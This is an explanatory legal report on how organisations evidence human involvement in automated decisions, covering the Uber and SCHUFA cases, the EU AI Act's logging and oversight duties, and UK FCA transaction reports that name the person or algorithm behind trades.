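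Dutch law normally requires the party relying on a fact to prove it. That would make most claims of this kind hopeless, because it is very hard for a driver to prove that nobody at Uber looked at a file. In practice, the Court of Appeal expected the drivers to contest Uber's account and Uber then to support it.

Slides from the following November on Zwenneblog (2023) raise the question of whether a companion ruling issued the same day, on drivers' access to their data, partly reversed the burden of proof. A narrower reading is that a company must answer an allegation in detail when it alone holds the relevant facts. Claimants must still be specific in other respects. The same slides quote a Dutch ruling against a foundation that had not said clearly enough which uses of data it blamed on two Facebook companies.

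EU law helps the claimants somewhat, because the GDPR's accountability principle requires an organisation that controls the use of personal data to be able to demonstrate that the use is lawful. The Court of Justice of the European Union repeated this in the SCHUFA judgment. It would be natural to apply the principle to human reviewers and require the company to prove the human review, but neither the SCHUFA judgment nor the Court's 2025 ruling on explanations decides that point.

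### Penalties without any review

The Court of Appeal also ordered Uber to explain its automated decisions, rejecting its argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had not complied. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, published by ADCU, the drivers' union behind the case, reports that the penalty order concerned two drivers, in the UK and Portugal, and added €4,000 for each further day of delay.

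A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824.99 million. The case began with a complaint to the French privacy regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud and when it suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings.

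Uber says it will appeal. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says it never automated permanent removals. It also says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

The Amsterdam judges had asked whether a claimed review was real, while the regulator found that these decisions had none. The difference is partly due to timing. Even if employees reviewed every permanent removal, as Uber says, the automatic suspension had already stopped the driver's income by then. A record of the final review would be misleading if it omitted that suspension.

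### Explaining a refusal over €10 a month

A person who knows that software made a decision may still be unable to challenge it. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached its result, it cited trade secrecy.

The information Dun & Bradstreet did give CK indicated that her credit was very good, although the assessment used by the phone company had found her unable to afford €10 a month. An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted the company to hand over CK's data, the formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

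In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Court said in a press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

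If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The customer gets a readable explanation and an official can check it against the actual calculation, whereas a single record may serve both purposes badly.

The suggested explanation is a counterfactual test that changes the applicant's data, not the reviewer's action. A lender could tell an applicant that another €200 of monthly income would have secured the loan without knowing whether its officer would ever have overruled the model. To give even this explanation truthfully, the lender would have to keep the applicant's data and the version of the model it used.

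Metikoš (2023) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the right to this information covers all automated decision-making or only the decisions that Article 22 restricts. On the narrower view, a company that proves a person really decided may no longer owe the applicant this explanation of the software's part. That would give companies an awkward incentive to prove human involvement.

### British and Californian definitions

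The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, "the extent to which the decision is reached by means of profiling". This requirement resembles the EU court's concern with heavy reliance on a score, but it is one factor in judging the human's role and does not make the score itself the decision.

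The Act also lets companies make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about the decisions and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. British companies therefore have less reason than EU companies to add a reviewer for show. Ministers can also specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

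The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, had already addressed the point in guidance written for the earlier law. Under that guidance, reviewers must be more than a token presence, weigh the system's recommendation along with other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The regulator set out to replace the guidance after the Act passed.

California's rules are more precise about the reviewer. They came into force in January 2026, and businesses already using the technology have until January 2027 to meet the duties that concern it. The rules apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". To count as involved, a reviewer must:

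- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

An employee who sees only a score and a red bar would probably fail the second requirement if the payslips were available and relevant. An employee who reads everything and always agrees could pass, because the definition does not require the review to ever change a result.

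An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human decision. California's privacy regulator dropped that wording, which was closer to the SCHUFA test. The rules might not cover the invented lender at all, because the underlying privacy statute exempts personal information subject to the main federal financial privacy law.

### What an organisation would have to produce

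No court or regulator has issued one list of evidence that covers all of these tests. The table shows what the tests imply for the seven questions.

| Question | Evidence that would help | Where the need comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | The reviewer's identity, training and authority | British guidance; California |
| What did they see? | The system's output and the other material they considered | EU guidelines; California |
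| What could they do? | Proof that the reviewer could change the result | British guidance; California |
| Did they examine the case? | Notes of what they checked, and any contact with the person affected | Uber |
| Did it make a difference? | Reasons in the individual file; how often a low score leads to refusal | Uber; SCHUFA |
| Is the record unaltered? | None of these tests sets a specific standard | – |
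| Is it complete? | Where the score came from, the data and calculation behind it, and any automatic step before the review | SCHUFA; Dun & Bradstreet; the 2026 fine |

The invented lender would need figures for all its applicants as well as a file on each refusal, because SCHUFA's "draws strongly" test concerns a pattern across applicants that can't be seen in any single file. Even if the lender kept an excellent file on every refusal, the agency's score could still count as an automated decision.

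None of these rules requires the company to prove that its reviewer would have decided differently given different advice. The Amsterdam court accepted an interview as enough, and California accepts informed analysis by someone with authority. These are practical substitutes for a fact that is usually impossible to establish. A reviewer can meet these requirements and still defer to the software every time.

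Courts will also have to deal with decisions that are too frequent for individual review. In a 2026 collective claim, WIE International argues that Uber breaches Article 22 when its software decides which driver to offer each ride and how much to pay for it. If the claim succeeds, Uber would need one of the article's exceptions, since its employees could hardly approve every fare. The most useful record of human involvement would then probably come from cases where a driver objected and a person reviewed the decision.

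## The EU AI Act: what must be logged and when a person must be named

The courts in the SCHUFA and Uber cases had to rely on whatever evidence the companies had kept. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires certain AI systems to keep logs as they run. For most of these systems, the log doesn't have to include who reviewed the output. But if the software recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces, the log must include the names of the people who checked a match, and normally at least two people must check it.

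These duties cover "high-risk" systems. Some are parts of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. Others are put to uses that the Act lists as sensitive. According to the National Law Review, the list includes employment, education, law enforcement and credit assessment, so the invented lender's model would be high-risk. The duties do not apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for products.

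### What the Act demands, and of whom

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after release, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. These purposes do not include explaining why an individual applicant was refused.

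Article 12 does not list the events to be logged. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, and says the choice should follow from the system's purpose and a risk assessment. On a literal reading, the lender's model could log its inputs, scores and errors and comply without identifying the loan officer. She may also confirm the refusal outside the AI system, in the ordinary loan software that receives the model's score. In that case, the model's log may have no trace of her.

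Human oversight has its own article. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
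- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 concerns what people are able to do, but it does not require a record of whether they did any of it in a particular case.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them. Providers have a matching duty to keep logs under Article 19, as Baig and Kazmi explain in *Article 19*, written for the compliance software company Securiti.

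| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that can log relevant events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 14 | Provider, partly through measures the deployer carries out | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively | While the system is in use |
| 19 | Provider | Keeping the logs it controls | At least six months |
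| 26 | Deployer | Competent overseers with authority and support; keeping the logs it controls | Oversight during use; logs for at least six months |

A dispute can last longer than the six-month minimum for keeping logs. Nick van Terheyden waited seven months for an outside doctor to find his blood test justified, and Frances Walter waited more than a year for a judge's ruling. A European deployer that deleted its logs at six months would have had none left to show either of them by then. However, the retention period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws can change it. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents they hold under financial services law, so that law would largely determine how long the lender keeps them.

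A retention rule also doesn't guarantee that a company has the logs. According to an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover the AI systems in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### One match, two names

The stricter rules cover *remote biometric identification*, in which software identifies people by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. A banking app that only checks whether a customer is the account holder is not in this category.

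Article 12 requires at least four log entries for remote identification. Article 14(5) forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

Suppose a football club is legally allowed to use cameras to find banned supporters. In 2028, its software matches a man at the gate with someone on the banned list. Two security officers confirm the match and a steward turns him away. The table shows the log entries the club would need.

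| Required entry | What the club records | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end of each use | 4 March 2028, 16:30 to 19:10 | When the match occurred and how long each officer looked at it |
| Reference database | The list of banned supporters | Which person on the list the software picked, and whether the list was up to date |
| Input data that led to a match | A camera image of the man | What else the officers saw, such as the photograph on file or a similarity score |
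| People involved in verifying the result | Two names | What each officer concluded, in what order, and whether one knew the other's answer |

If the club treats each search as a separate use, the first entry would also give the time of the match. The Act defines "input data" as the data from which a system produces its output (quoted in the annotated text of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*), so the third entry covers the camera image but not the software's answer.

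The most important gap is that the four entries don't show whether the officers judged separately. Suppose each officer, working alone, would confirm one false match in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only one false match in 25. If the second officer copies the first, both will confirm one in five, the same as with one officer.

Even honest separate judgements may not achieve one in 25, because a man who looks like a banned supporter will probably fool both officers. To show that they judged separately, the club could hide the first officer's answer from the second and record both answers with their times. The Act allows this but does not list it among the minimum log entries.

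So the four entries answer the first of the seven questions fairly well and the second only in part. They don't show what the officers could do, or whether those officers examined the images or affected the outcome. An outsider could not work out how often officers reject the software's matches, since the officers' verdicts don't have to be logged. The entries also omit searches that found no match, and Article 12 has no rule on protecting a log from later changes.

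The names are still useful, because an investigator can ask the two officers what they did. The families suing UnitedHealth needed a court order to get such names.

### When one person, or none, may be enough

The two-person rule does not apply to a use in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate for that use. This could exempt many of the cases in which a wrong match does the most damage, because the person can be arrested or refused entry at the border.

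It is unclear whether the log must still name a reviewer in an exempt case. Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who verified the result, "as referred to in Article 14(5)". A police force could argue that if Article 14(5) doesn't require verification, there is nobody to name. But the exception could also be read as removing only the need for a second person, so that the log must still identify the first.

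Article 26 sets separate safeguards for police who run biometric identification software on recorded footage. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must ask a court, or an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to court review, for authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. They must document every use in the police file, and regulators can ask to see these records, except for sensitive operational details.

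Police also may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely" on the software's output. The wording resembles Article 22 of the GDPR and raises the same problem of showing that a person contributed to the decision.

### Who owes the explanation and who has the evidence

The football club might run its own cameras, but many organisations rent AI software from a supplier that depends on other suppliers, so no single log covers the whole decision. Piernot and Ana Jankov write in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (IAPP, November 2026) that, as a result, the organisation with the legal duty often lacks the evidence to explain a decision, even though EU law is getting better at identifying that organisation.

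According to Piernot and Jankov, companies often log what goes into an outside AI service and what comes out. They may not log the model version, the instructions given to the model, the documents it retrieved, the thresholds, or any later processing of the result. Suppliers also update or replace their models, so a system tested in spring may behave differently by autumn.

Suppose the lender rents its credit model and refuses an applicant in April. The supplier updates the model in June, and the applicant complains in October. The lender has her application, her score and a record of the officer's click, but perhaps only the supplier knows which version produced the score and where the cut-off was. Article 26 requires the lender to tell applicants that it uses the system, and Article 86 lets people affected by many high-risk decisions ask the deployer to explain the system's role. But the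 lender has to keep only the logs under its control, so it could meet that duty and still be unable to answer her.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), generally called the Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties and also changed the rules for suppliers. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. Breaking the agreement requirement can lead to a fine.

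This should help the provider get information from its own suppliers, but it doesn't entitle the lender to the suppliers' logs when an applicant complains. The lender would have to negotiate that access in its contract, preferably before the first complaint. Technical methods can link different organisations' logs, but they are of little use if a supplier refuses to share.

This arrangement helps critics who would hold the system's owner responsible, because a regulator can hold the lender to its duties without first reconstructing what every supplier's software did. It also complicates their position, because the "owner" is harder to identify when one company chose the cut-off, another trained the model and a third changed it in June.

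### Will a recorded approval count as oversight?

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but does not specify how a deployer should prove it. In June 2026 several practitioners debated this on a forum hosted by the European Commission, which did not endorse their views. Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, gave the example of a clinician who overrides a high-confidence AI recommendation. Phiri wrote that six months later many organisations could show that the override happened, but far fewer could show what was on the clinician's screen, which model version was running, or whether it was still possible to intervene.

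Royce Priem replied that some of these facts exist only at the moment of the decision, so nobody can reconstruct them later unless the software recorded them. For example, a log may show that the officer had the authority to press "reject" on a recommendation, but not that the refusal letter had already gone out when she opened the file.

Remy Wehrung doubted that organisations would have people document every decision and expected them to use AI monitoring software instead. Mototsugu Shiraki objected that such software can check that a review took place but can't supply reasons the reviewer never gave. He proposed recording what the decision was about, what the reviewer wanted to achieve, the limits of their authority, and their reasons. Phiri and Shiraki were each promoting their own record format, so both had an interest in finding ordinary logs inadequate.

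*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026), a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 where people and AI systems work together. It proposes also recording when authority passes between person and system, whether the system kept to its declared role, when someone exercised oversight, how people repaired misunderstandings, and who owned the final decision. It illustrates the format with an invented hiring process and a Canadian case about an airline's chatbot.

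This would be a much better record, but the paper's claim that Article 12 already requires it is doubtful. The article requires reviewers to be named for only one category of system, which suggests that legislators chose not to require it for others. The best support for the paper's claim is the third purpose of the logs, monitoring the system in use, because a deployer can hardly monitor oversight that isn't recorded.

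It is also reasonable to argue that a recorded approval will often be enough. Article 14 requires that people be "enabled" to oversee a system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and a trained officer with a working "reject" button arguably is. According to Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, it could be enough for the system to automatically record the two people's separate verifications of a biometric match, to avoid unnecessary burdens and delays.

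The IAPP article on evidence gaps takes a position between these. It says an organisational chart does not prove oversight, and calls for a named reviewer, their decision-making authority, the events that should make them intervene, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A deployer could prepare most of this once for each system, which would be far less work than documenting every decision, but an applicant would learn little from it about her own refusal.

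No court has decided whether a recorded approval satisfies Article 14, since the duties don't apply yet. An approval by a competent person will probably satisfy much of the article's wording, but it is weak evidence that the oversight was effective. If an officer confirms a refusal every six seconds all day, the log could help a regulator show that her oversight was ineffective.

### The cost to privacy

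Most of the evidence that would settle these questions is personal data. In the football example, the minimum log contains an image of a man's face and the names of two employees. Even if the match was wrong, the club must keep the man's image for months, subject to data protection law. The rule limits the data somewhat, because the club doesn't have to log the faces of people who passed the camera without a match.

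Better evidence about the lender's officer would require closer surveillance of her work. A detailed log meant to reveal rushed reviews could also lead to more of them if her manager used it to track her speed, as Cigna did with its doctors.

The AI Act leaves most of these problems to other laws. As published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the Act applies EU data protection and privacy law to personal data processed under it. Article 26 lets that law change the six-month minimum for keeping logs. It also requires deployers to use the provider's information when they must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of the risks to the people concerned.

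Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must also tell the workers who will be "subject to" it, and their representatives. This clearly applies to an employee whose performance the system scores. It applies less clearly to a loan officer who uses the system to assess other people, even if the system logs everything she does.

The rules for police contain a sharper conflict. If a court refuses to authorise a search of recorded footage, the police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. They must also document every search in the police file. They can presumably keep a note that the search took place, but they may have to destroy the images that would show whom it affected.

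### Dates, standards and guidelines

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance and to member states' slowness in setting up supervisory authorities. It leaves the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 unchanged. It softens a general duty to train staff, so companies must now support "AI literacy" without guaranteeing that any employee reaches a particular level. Deployers must still choose competent people for oversight.

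| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for listed uses, including credit assessment and remote biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for AI in certain large EU IT systems |

The last two dates appear in the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. For products, the Commission can also limit some duties, including those in Articles 12, 14 and 19, where other EU product laws give at least equivalent protection. It must specify these cases by August 2027.

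The standards are meant to turn the general duty to log into practical requirements. Companies that follow an officially recognised European standard are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. A European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), had gone out to national standards bodies for comment in May. Neither standard was finished. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970, which would leave companies less than six months before the first deadline.

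The European draft covers only logging, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, so it may help the lender's supplier more than the lender. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own guideline to Article 14, on oversight, but a national guideline can't settle the question for the whole EU.

The Commission could do more to settle it. By July 2026 it had issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk and on transparency, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The Omnibus also requires guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include the rules on logging and oversight and the duties of deployers. It gives no date for these guidelines, only a general statement that support should be ready in good time.

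Many older systems may never have to meet the new requirements. If a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a system on the market before the relevant deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties, unless the design changes significantly. The lender could therefore start using such a model in 2029 and have no duty under the AI Act to keep its logs.

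## Securities trading: reports that name the person or algorithm behind a trade

From December 2027, the AI Act will require reviewers' names in the logs of only one kind of system. Investment firms in Europe have had to identify the person or algorithm behind many of their trades since 2018. They report this to a financial regulator by the end of the next working day, along with the price, quantity, client and other details. The regulator uses the reports mainly to detect market abuse, such as insider dealing.

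These rules began as EU law, and the United Kingdom kept its own version after leaving the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, has rewritten that version with effect from April 2028. Firms will still have to name a decision-maker in their own reports, but each report has room for only one name per decision. Where several people or algorithms contribute to a decision, the firm chooses which one to name.

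### Field 57 and field 59

A transaction report currently has 65 fields. Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm that made the investment decision, meaning the choice to buy or sell. Field 59 identifies the person or algorithm responsible for execution, which includes choosing the market or another firm to pass the order to, and setting any condition on how the order is carried out.

A firm fills in field 57 only when it makes the investment decision for itself or under a discretionary mandate, which is a client's permission to invest without asking each time (Article 8, in the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*). If a customer tells a broker to buy 100 shares, the customer made the decision, so the broker leaves the field blank. The broker may still have to complete field 59, because someone or something at the firm probably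 chose where to buy the shares. Article 9, in the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for execution of a transaction*, covers that choice.

Each firm assigns identifiers to its own algorithms. An identifier must be unique to a set of code or a trading strategy, regardless of what or where the algorithm trades. The firm must use it consistently and can never reassign it to a different algorithm. This lets a regulator collect every reported trade attributed to one algorithm over several years, which would be impossible if the firm wrote only "algorithm" in the field.

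A firm may assign the identifier to a strategy instead of a set of code, so it could arguably retrain a model every week and keep the same identifier. If two firms rent the same model from a supplier, each assigns its own identifier, so the reports would not show that the trades came from the same model.

The report uses a national identifier for people. Some people's identifiers combine their date of birth with the first five letters of their first name and of their surname. For Maya Brown, a trader born on 12 March 1990, the identifier would be a country code followed by 19900312MAYA#BROWN. This is much better than the lender's user name because it refers to one person wherever she works, though it doesn't prove that she was at the keyboard.

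### One purchase, three contributors

Suppose Maya Brown works for an asset manager that invests a pension fund's money under a discretionary mandate. A model recommends buying 20,000 shares in a food company. She accepts ten seconds later and sets a maximum price of £4.20 a share. A second algorithm then divides the purchase into small orders and decides when and where to place each one.

The price limit is a condition on execution, so Brown and the second algorithm both played a part in that decision. When a person and an algorithm are both involved in execution, Article 9 requires the firm to determine which was "primarily responsible", using criteria it set in advance.

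Article 8 has a similar rule for the investment decision, but it covers only decisions made by several people, not those made by a person and an algorithm together. The asset manager must therefore determine whether the model made the decision or only advised Brown, and enter one of them in field 57.

| Criterion the firm might set | Field | Who or what the report names |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever gives final approval | 57 | Maya Brown |
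| Whoever selects the share and the amount | 57 | The model |
| Whoever sets the price limit | 59 | Maya Brown |
| Whoever chooses the markets and the timing | 59 | The execution algorithm |

Two honest firms could therefore describe the same purchase differently. One might report a human investment decision with algorithmic execution, and the other the reverse. The report does not include the firm's criteria for choosing which person or algorithm to name, so a reader would have to ask the firm to explain its choice. But setting the criteria in advance prevents the firm from waiting until a trade goes wrong to make that choice.

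The choice also discards information that the firm already has. If the asset manager would have bought the shares only with both the model's recommendation and Brown's approval, each has a degree of responsibility of 1 in Chockler and Halpern's sense, but the field has room for only one of them.

The reports also omit Brown's disagreements with the model. If the model makes 100 recommendations and she rejects 30, the regulator receives reports on the 70 resulting purchases. It would receive the same reports if the model had made only those 70 recommendations and she had accepted them all. Nobody could calculate her override rate or her ResQu score from these reports, however accurate they were.

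### Which names survive the reform

The FCA consulted on its reforms in November 2025 and published the result in August 2026 as policy statement PS26/15. The new rules reduce the report from 65 fields to 52. They keep fields 57 and 59, renumbered as 51 and 52, but remove the separate fields for the country of the branch supervising each decision-maker.

The FCA's *Markets in Financial Instruments (Record Keeping, Transaction Reporting and Financial Instrument Reference Data) Instrument* (2026) partly fills the gap in Article 8. Its rule on investment decisions applies where "more than one person or algorithm" decides, but it requires the firm to determine "the person" with primary responsibility. Read literally, the rule would require the asset manager to name Brown, however small her contribution.

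The FCA probably did not intend that. The same rule would make no sense for two algorithms with no person involved, and field 51 still accepts an algorithm's identifier. The matching rule on execution also refers first to "the person" but then requires criteria for choosing "the person or algorithm".

The new rules add to the uncertainty by defining an algorithm, for the execution field, as a system that carries out transactions automatically "without human intervention". The model that advises Brown would not meet that definition, because no trade happens until she accepts its advice. If the FCA also applied the definition to investment decisions, the report would have to name her. The FCA planned to publish draft guidelines in October 2026, which would be a sensible place to settle both points.

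The FCA lets each firm set its own criteria for primary responsibility, but it expects the person named to have some practical involvement in the decisions. It says that naming senior managers with little involvement in individual trades may not be appropriate. This should stop a firm from naming its head of trading in every report, but it also makes reports more likely to name the trader who clicked "accept", even if the head of trading chose the model and decided how many recommendations the trader had to handle.

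### Where the names disappear

The reform removes people's names from the many reports that trading venues file for other firms. Some firms that trade on British markets have no duty to report to the FCA themselves, often because they are based abroad, so the stock exchange or other trading venue has to report for them. Until now, the venue has also had to collect the identities of the people who made those firms' decisions.

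The FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026) gives two reasons for ending this requirement. The data is prone to errors because trading venues do not oversee the people concerned, and collecting it may discourage foreign firms from trading in Britain. The FCA acknowledges that the information is useful but doubts that it justifies the burden.

From April 2028, venues will enter the code "NPEX" where a person made the decision, but they must still identify algorithms. The change simplifies what more than 2,200 international firms have to provide. A regulator reading the reports will be able to follow one algorithm from trade to trade, but not one person, because every human decision-maker will have the same code. If the FCA needs a name, it plans to ask the firm or work with other public authorities.

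Venues can already benefit from the change because, since 3 August 2026, the FCA has not taken action against those that leave out people's identities. They must still report decisions made primarily by an algorithm. Some respondents to the consultation wanted venues to stop collecting names for all orders, but the FCA refused because it wants to link venues' order records to the reports that British firms submit themselves.

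Names can also disappear when one firm passes an order to another. The first firm does not have to send its own report if it gives the second firm certain details to include. Under the older rule, set out by the FCA (2019), those details included the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision at the first firm. The new rule cuts the details from ten to four and omits the decision-maker. Grant Thornton's *FCA consults on UK transaction reporting reforms* says that, under the proposal, the first firm would provide that information only on request.

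If Brown's employer used this arrangement, the broker's report would show the pension fund as the buyer and the asset manager as the fund's decision-maker, but it would not name Brown or the model. Responsibility would effectively fall on the system's owner, as critics of per-decision records recommend, but only because nobody had passed on the other names.

This arrangement may remain uncommon. Only 138 firms submitted reports for others in this way in 2025, down from 164 in 2024. Most respondents thought the new version was unworkable, partly because the two firms would still need a contract and have to share sensitive data. The FCA kept it as an option and expects it to suit companies within the same group, among others.

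### What the reports cost

The FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2025) estimates that British firms spend £493 million a year on transaction reporting. That figure covers the whole regime, including the systems that collect prices, client details and descriptions of complex products, so it does not measure what firms would save if they stopped naming decision-makers.

According to the consultation paper, firms submitted 653 million late or corrected reports in 2024, and such reports make up 9 per cent of all those the FCA receives. If both figures describe the same year, the total was about 7.3 billion reports, at an average cost of roughly 7p.

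Investment firms can evidently keep a record of every decision even when they make millions of them, provided the record is short and has a standard format. This partly answers critics who say that companies cannot. But the 7p does not cover a copy of Brown's screen or an account of her reasons. The cost per report would also be much higher for a firm with few trades, since some costs are fixed.

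The FCA expects its reforms to save firms £115.3 million a year. About £31.5 million of that comes from dropping products that trade only on EU markets. Another £11.9 million comes from requiring firms to correct three years of faulty reports by default instead of five.

### Errors that a check can find

The 653 million late and corrected reports do not show how often decision-makers' names were wrong. A firm may have resubmitted a report because of a wrong price or a missing product code, and some reports may have been missing altogether. The FCA's complaint about error-prone names concerns trading venues and applies less to a firm that reports on its own employees.

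Even simple fields are hard to report correctly. For each trade, the exchange generates a code that should appear in both the buyer's and the seller's reports. In a sample from the second quarter of 2026, the FCA found a matching rate of 87 per cent, up from 83 per cent a year earlier. A computer can check this code because it has one correct value, but it can't check primary responsibility in the same way, because the correct answer depends on each firm's criteria.

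Checks for missing reports are stronger. Firms must regularly compare their own records with samples of what the FCA received. Under the new rules, a firm's reports taken together must also reflect every change in its own and its clients' holdings. If the pension fund gained 20,000 food-company shares but the reports add up to 18,000, some purchases are missing or wrong. Comparing totals can't show whether a report names the wrong trader, because the name doesn't affect the number of shares.

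The reports are also harder to alter secretly than the records at Cigna or NaviHealth, because the regulator receives a copy soon after the trade. A firm that finds a mistake must cancel the original report and submit a replacement under the same reference number. Under the new rules, it must also notify the FCA promptly. Firms must keep records of orders and transactions for five years, ten times the AI Act's minimum for logs.

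The FCA argues that firms might invest too little in accurate reporting if they did not have to pay to fix their mistakes. Likewise, a hospital or lender that never has to correct its log of human reviews has much less reason to make it accurate in the first place.

The EU is reviewing its own reporting rules. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates national regulators, asked for evidence on simplifying financial transaction reporting in June 2025 and published its final report in July 2026. The FCA says the report raised issues similar to those in its own review. The EU has also applied a similar rule to crypto-asset firms, which must record the person or algorithm responsible for a decision but keep the records available for regulators instead of sending daily reports.

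### Accountability by office

British financial regulation also assigns responsibility before any trade takes place. The senior managers regime began with banks in 2016 and later expanded to most financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

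In May 2026, officials reportedly favoured a similar approach to AI, with overall accountability rather than a human in each loop. Under this approach, nobody has to decide whether Brown or the model chose the food company. Naming a responsible manager also costs no more as the number of trades grows, although supervising an AI system properly may still be expensive.

For the pension fund's purchase, the two approaches would provide very different evidence.

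| Question | Transaction report | Senior managers regime |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | One person or algorithm for each decision, by the firm's criteria | Names the manager in charge, whoever acted |
| What did they see? | Not recorded | What the manager knew about the system matters, but the firm must supply the evidence |
| What could they do? | Not recorded | The statement shows the manager's responsibilities, not Brown's options |
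| Did they examine the case? | Not recorded | Asks whether the manager supervised properly, not whether anyone studied this purchase |
| Did it make a difference? | Not tested | Asks whether the manager took reasonable steps to prevent a breach |
| Is the record unaltered? | The regulator has its own copy | The regulator has the statement, but the firm holds most evidence of supervision |
| Is it complete? | Checks can find missing trades, but rejected recommendations never appear | Does not record individual trades |

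Whether the algorithm's identifier or a person's name is more useful depends on what went wrong. Suppose the execution algorithm repeatedly places large orders and cancels them before anyone can trade, misleading other investors about demand. Trading venues record orders as well as completed trades, including the algorithm responsible. A regulator could use the algorithm's identifier to find the same pattern in many shares over several months. A senior manager's name would be little help in finding the pattern, but the regulator could ask that manager who tested the algorithm and who was supposed to monitor it.

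A fault in the model that advises the traders would be harder to detect. Suppose the model mistakenly has access to other clients' planned purchases and recommends shares just before those purchases push up the price. Over a year, 12 traders accept 600 such recommendations, and under the firm's criteria, its reports name whoever gave final approval. The reports would then show about 50 suspicious purchases by each trader, with nothing to connect them to the model. A trader who happened to make more of these purchases than the others might even appear to be responsible for the model's fault, an example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

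Accountability by office suits this case better once someone has noticed the problem. The manager in charge would have to explain why the model had the data and what checks the firm made before using it. The investigation would depend on records of testing, access rights and staff complaints. Most of these cover the whole system rather than individual decisions, so a better record of Brown's ten seconds would add very little.

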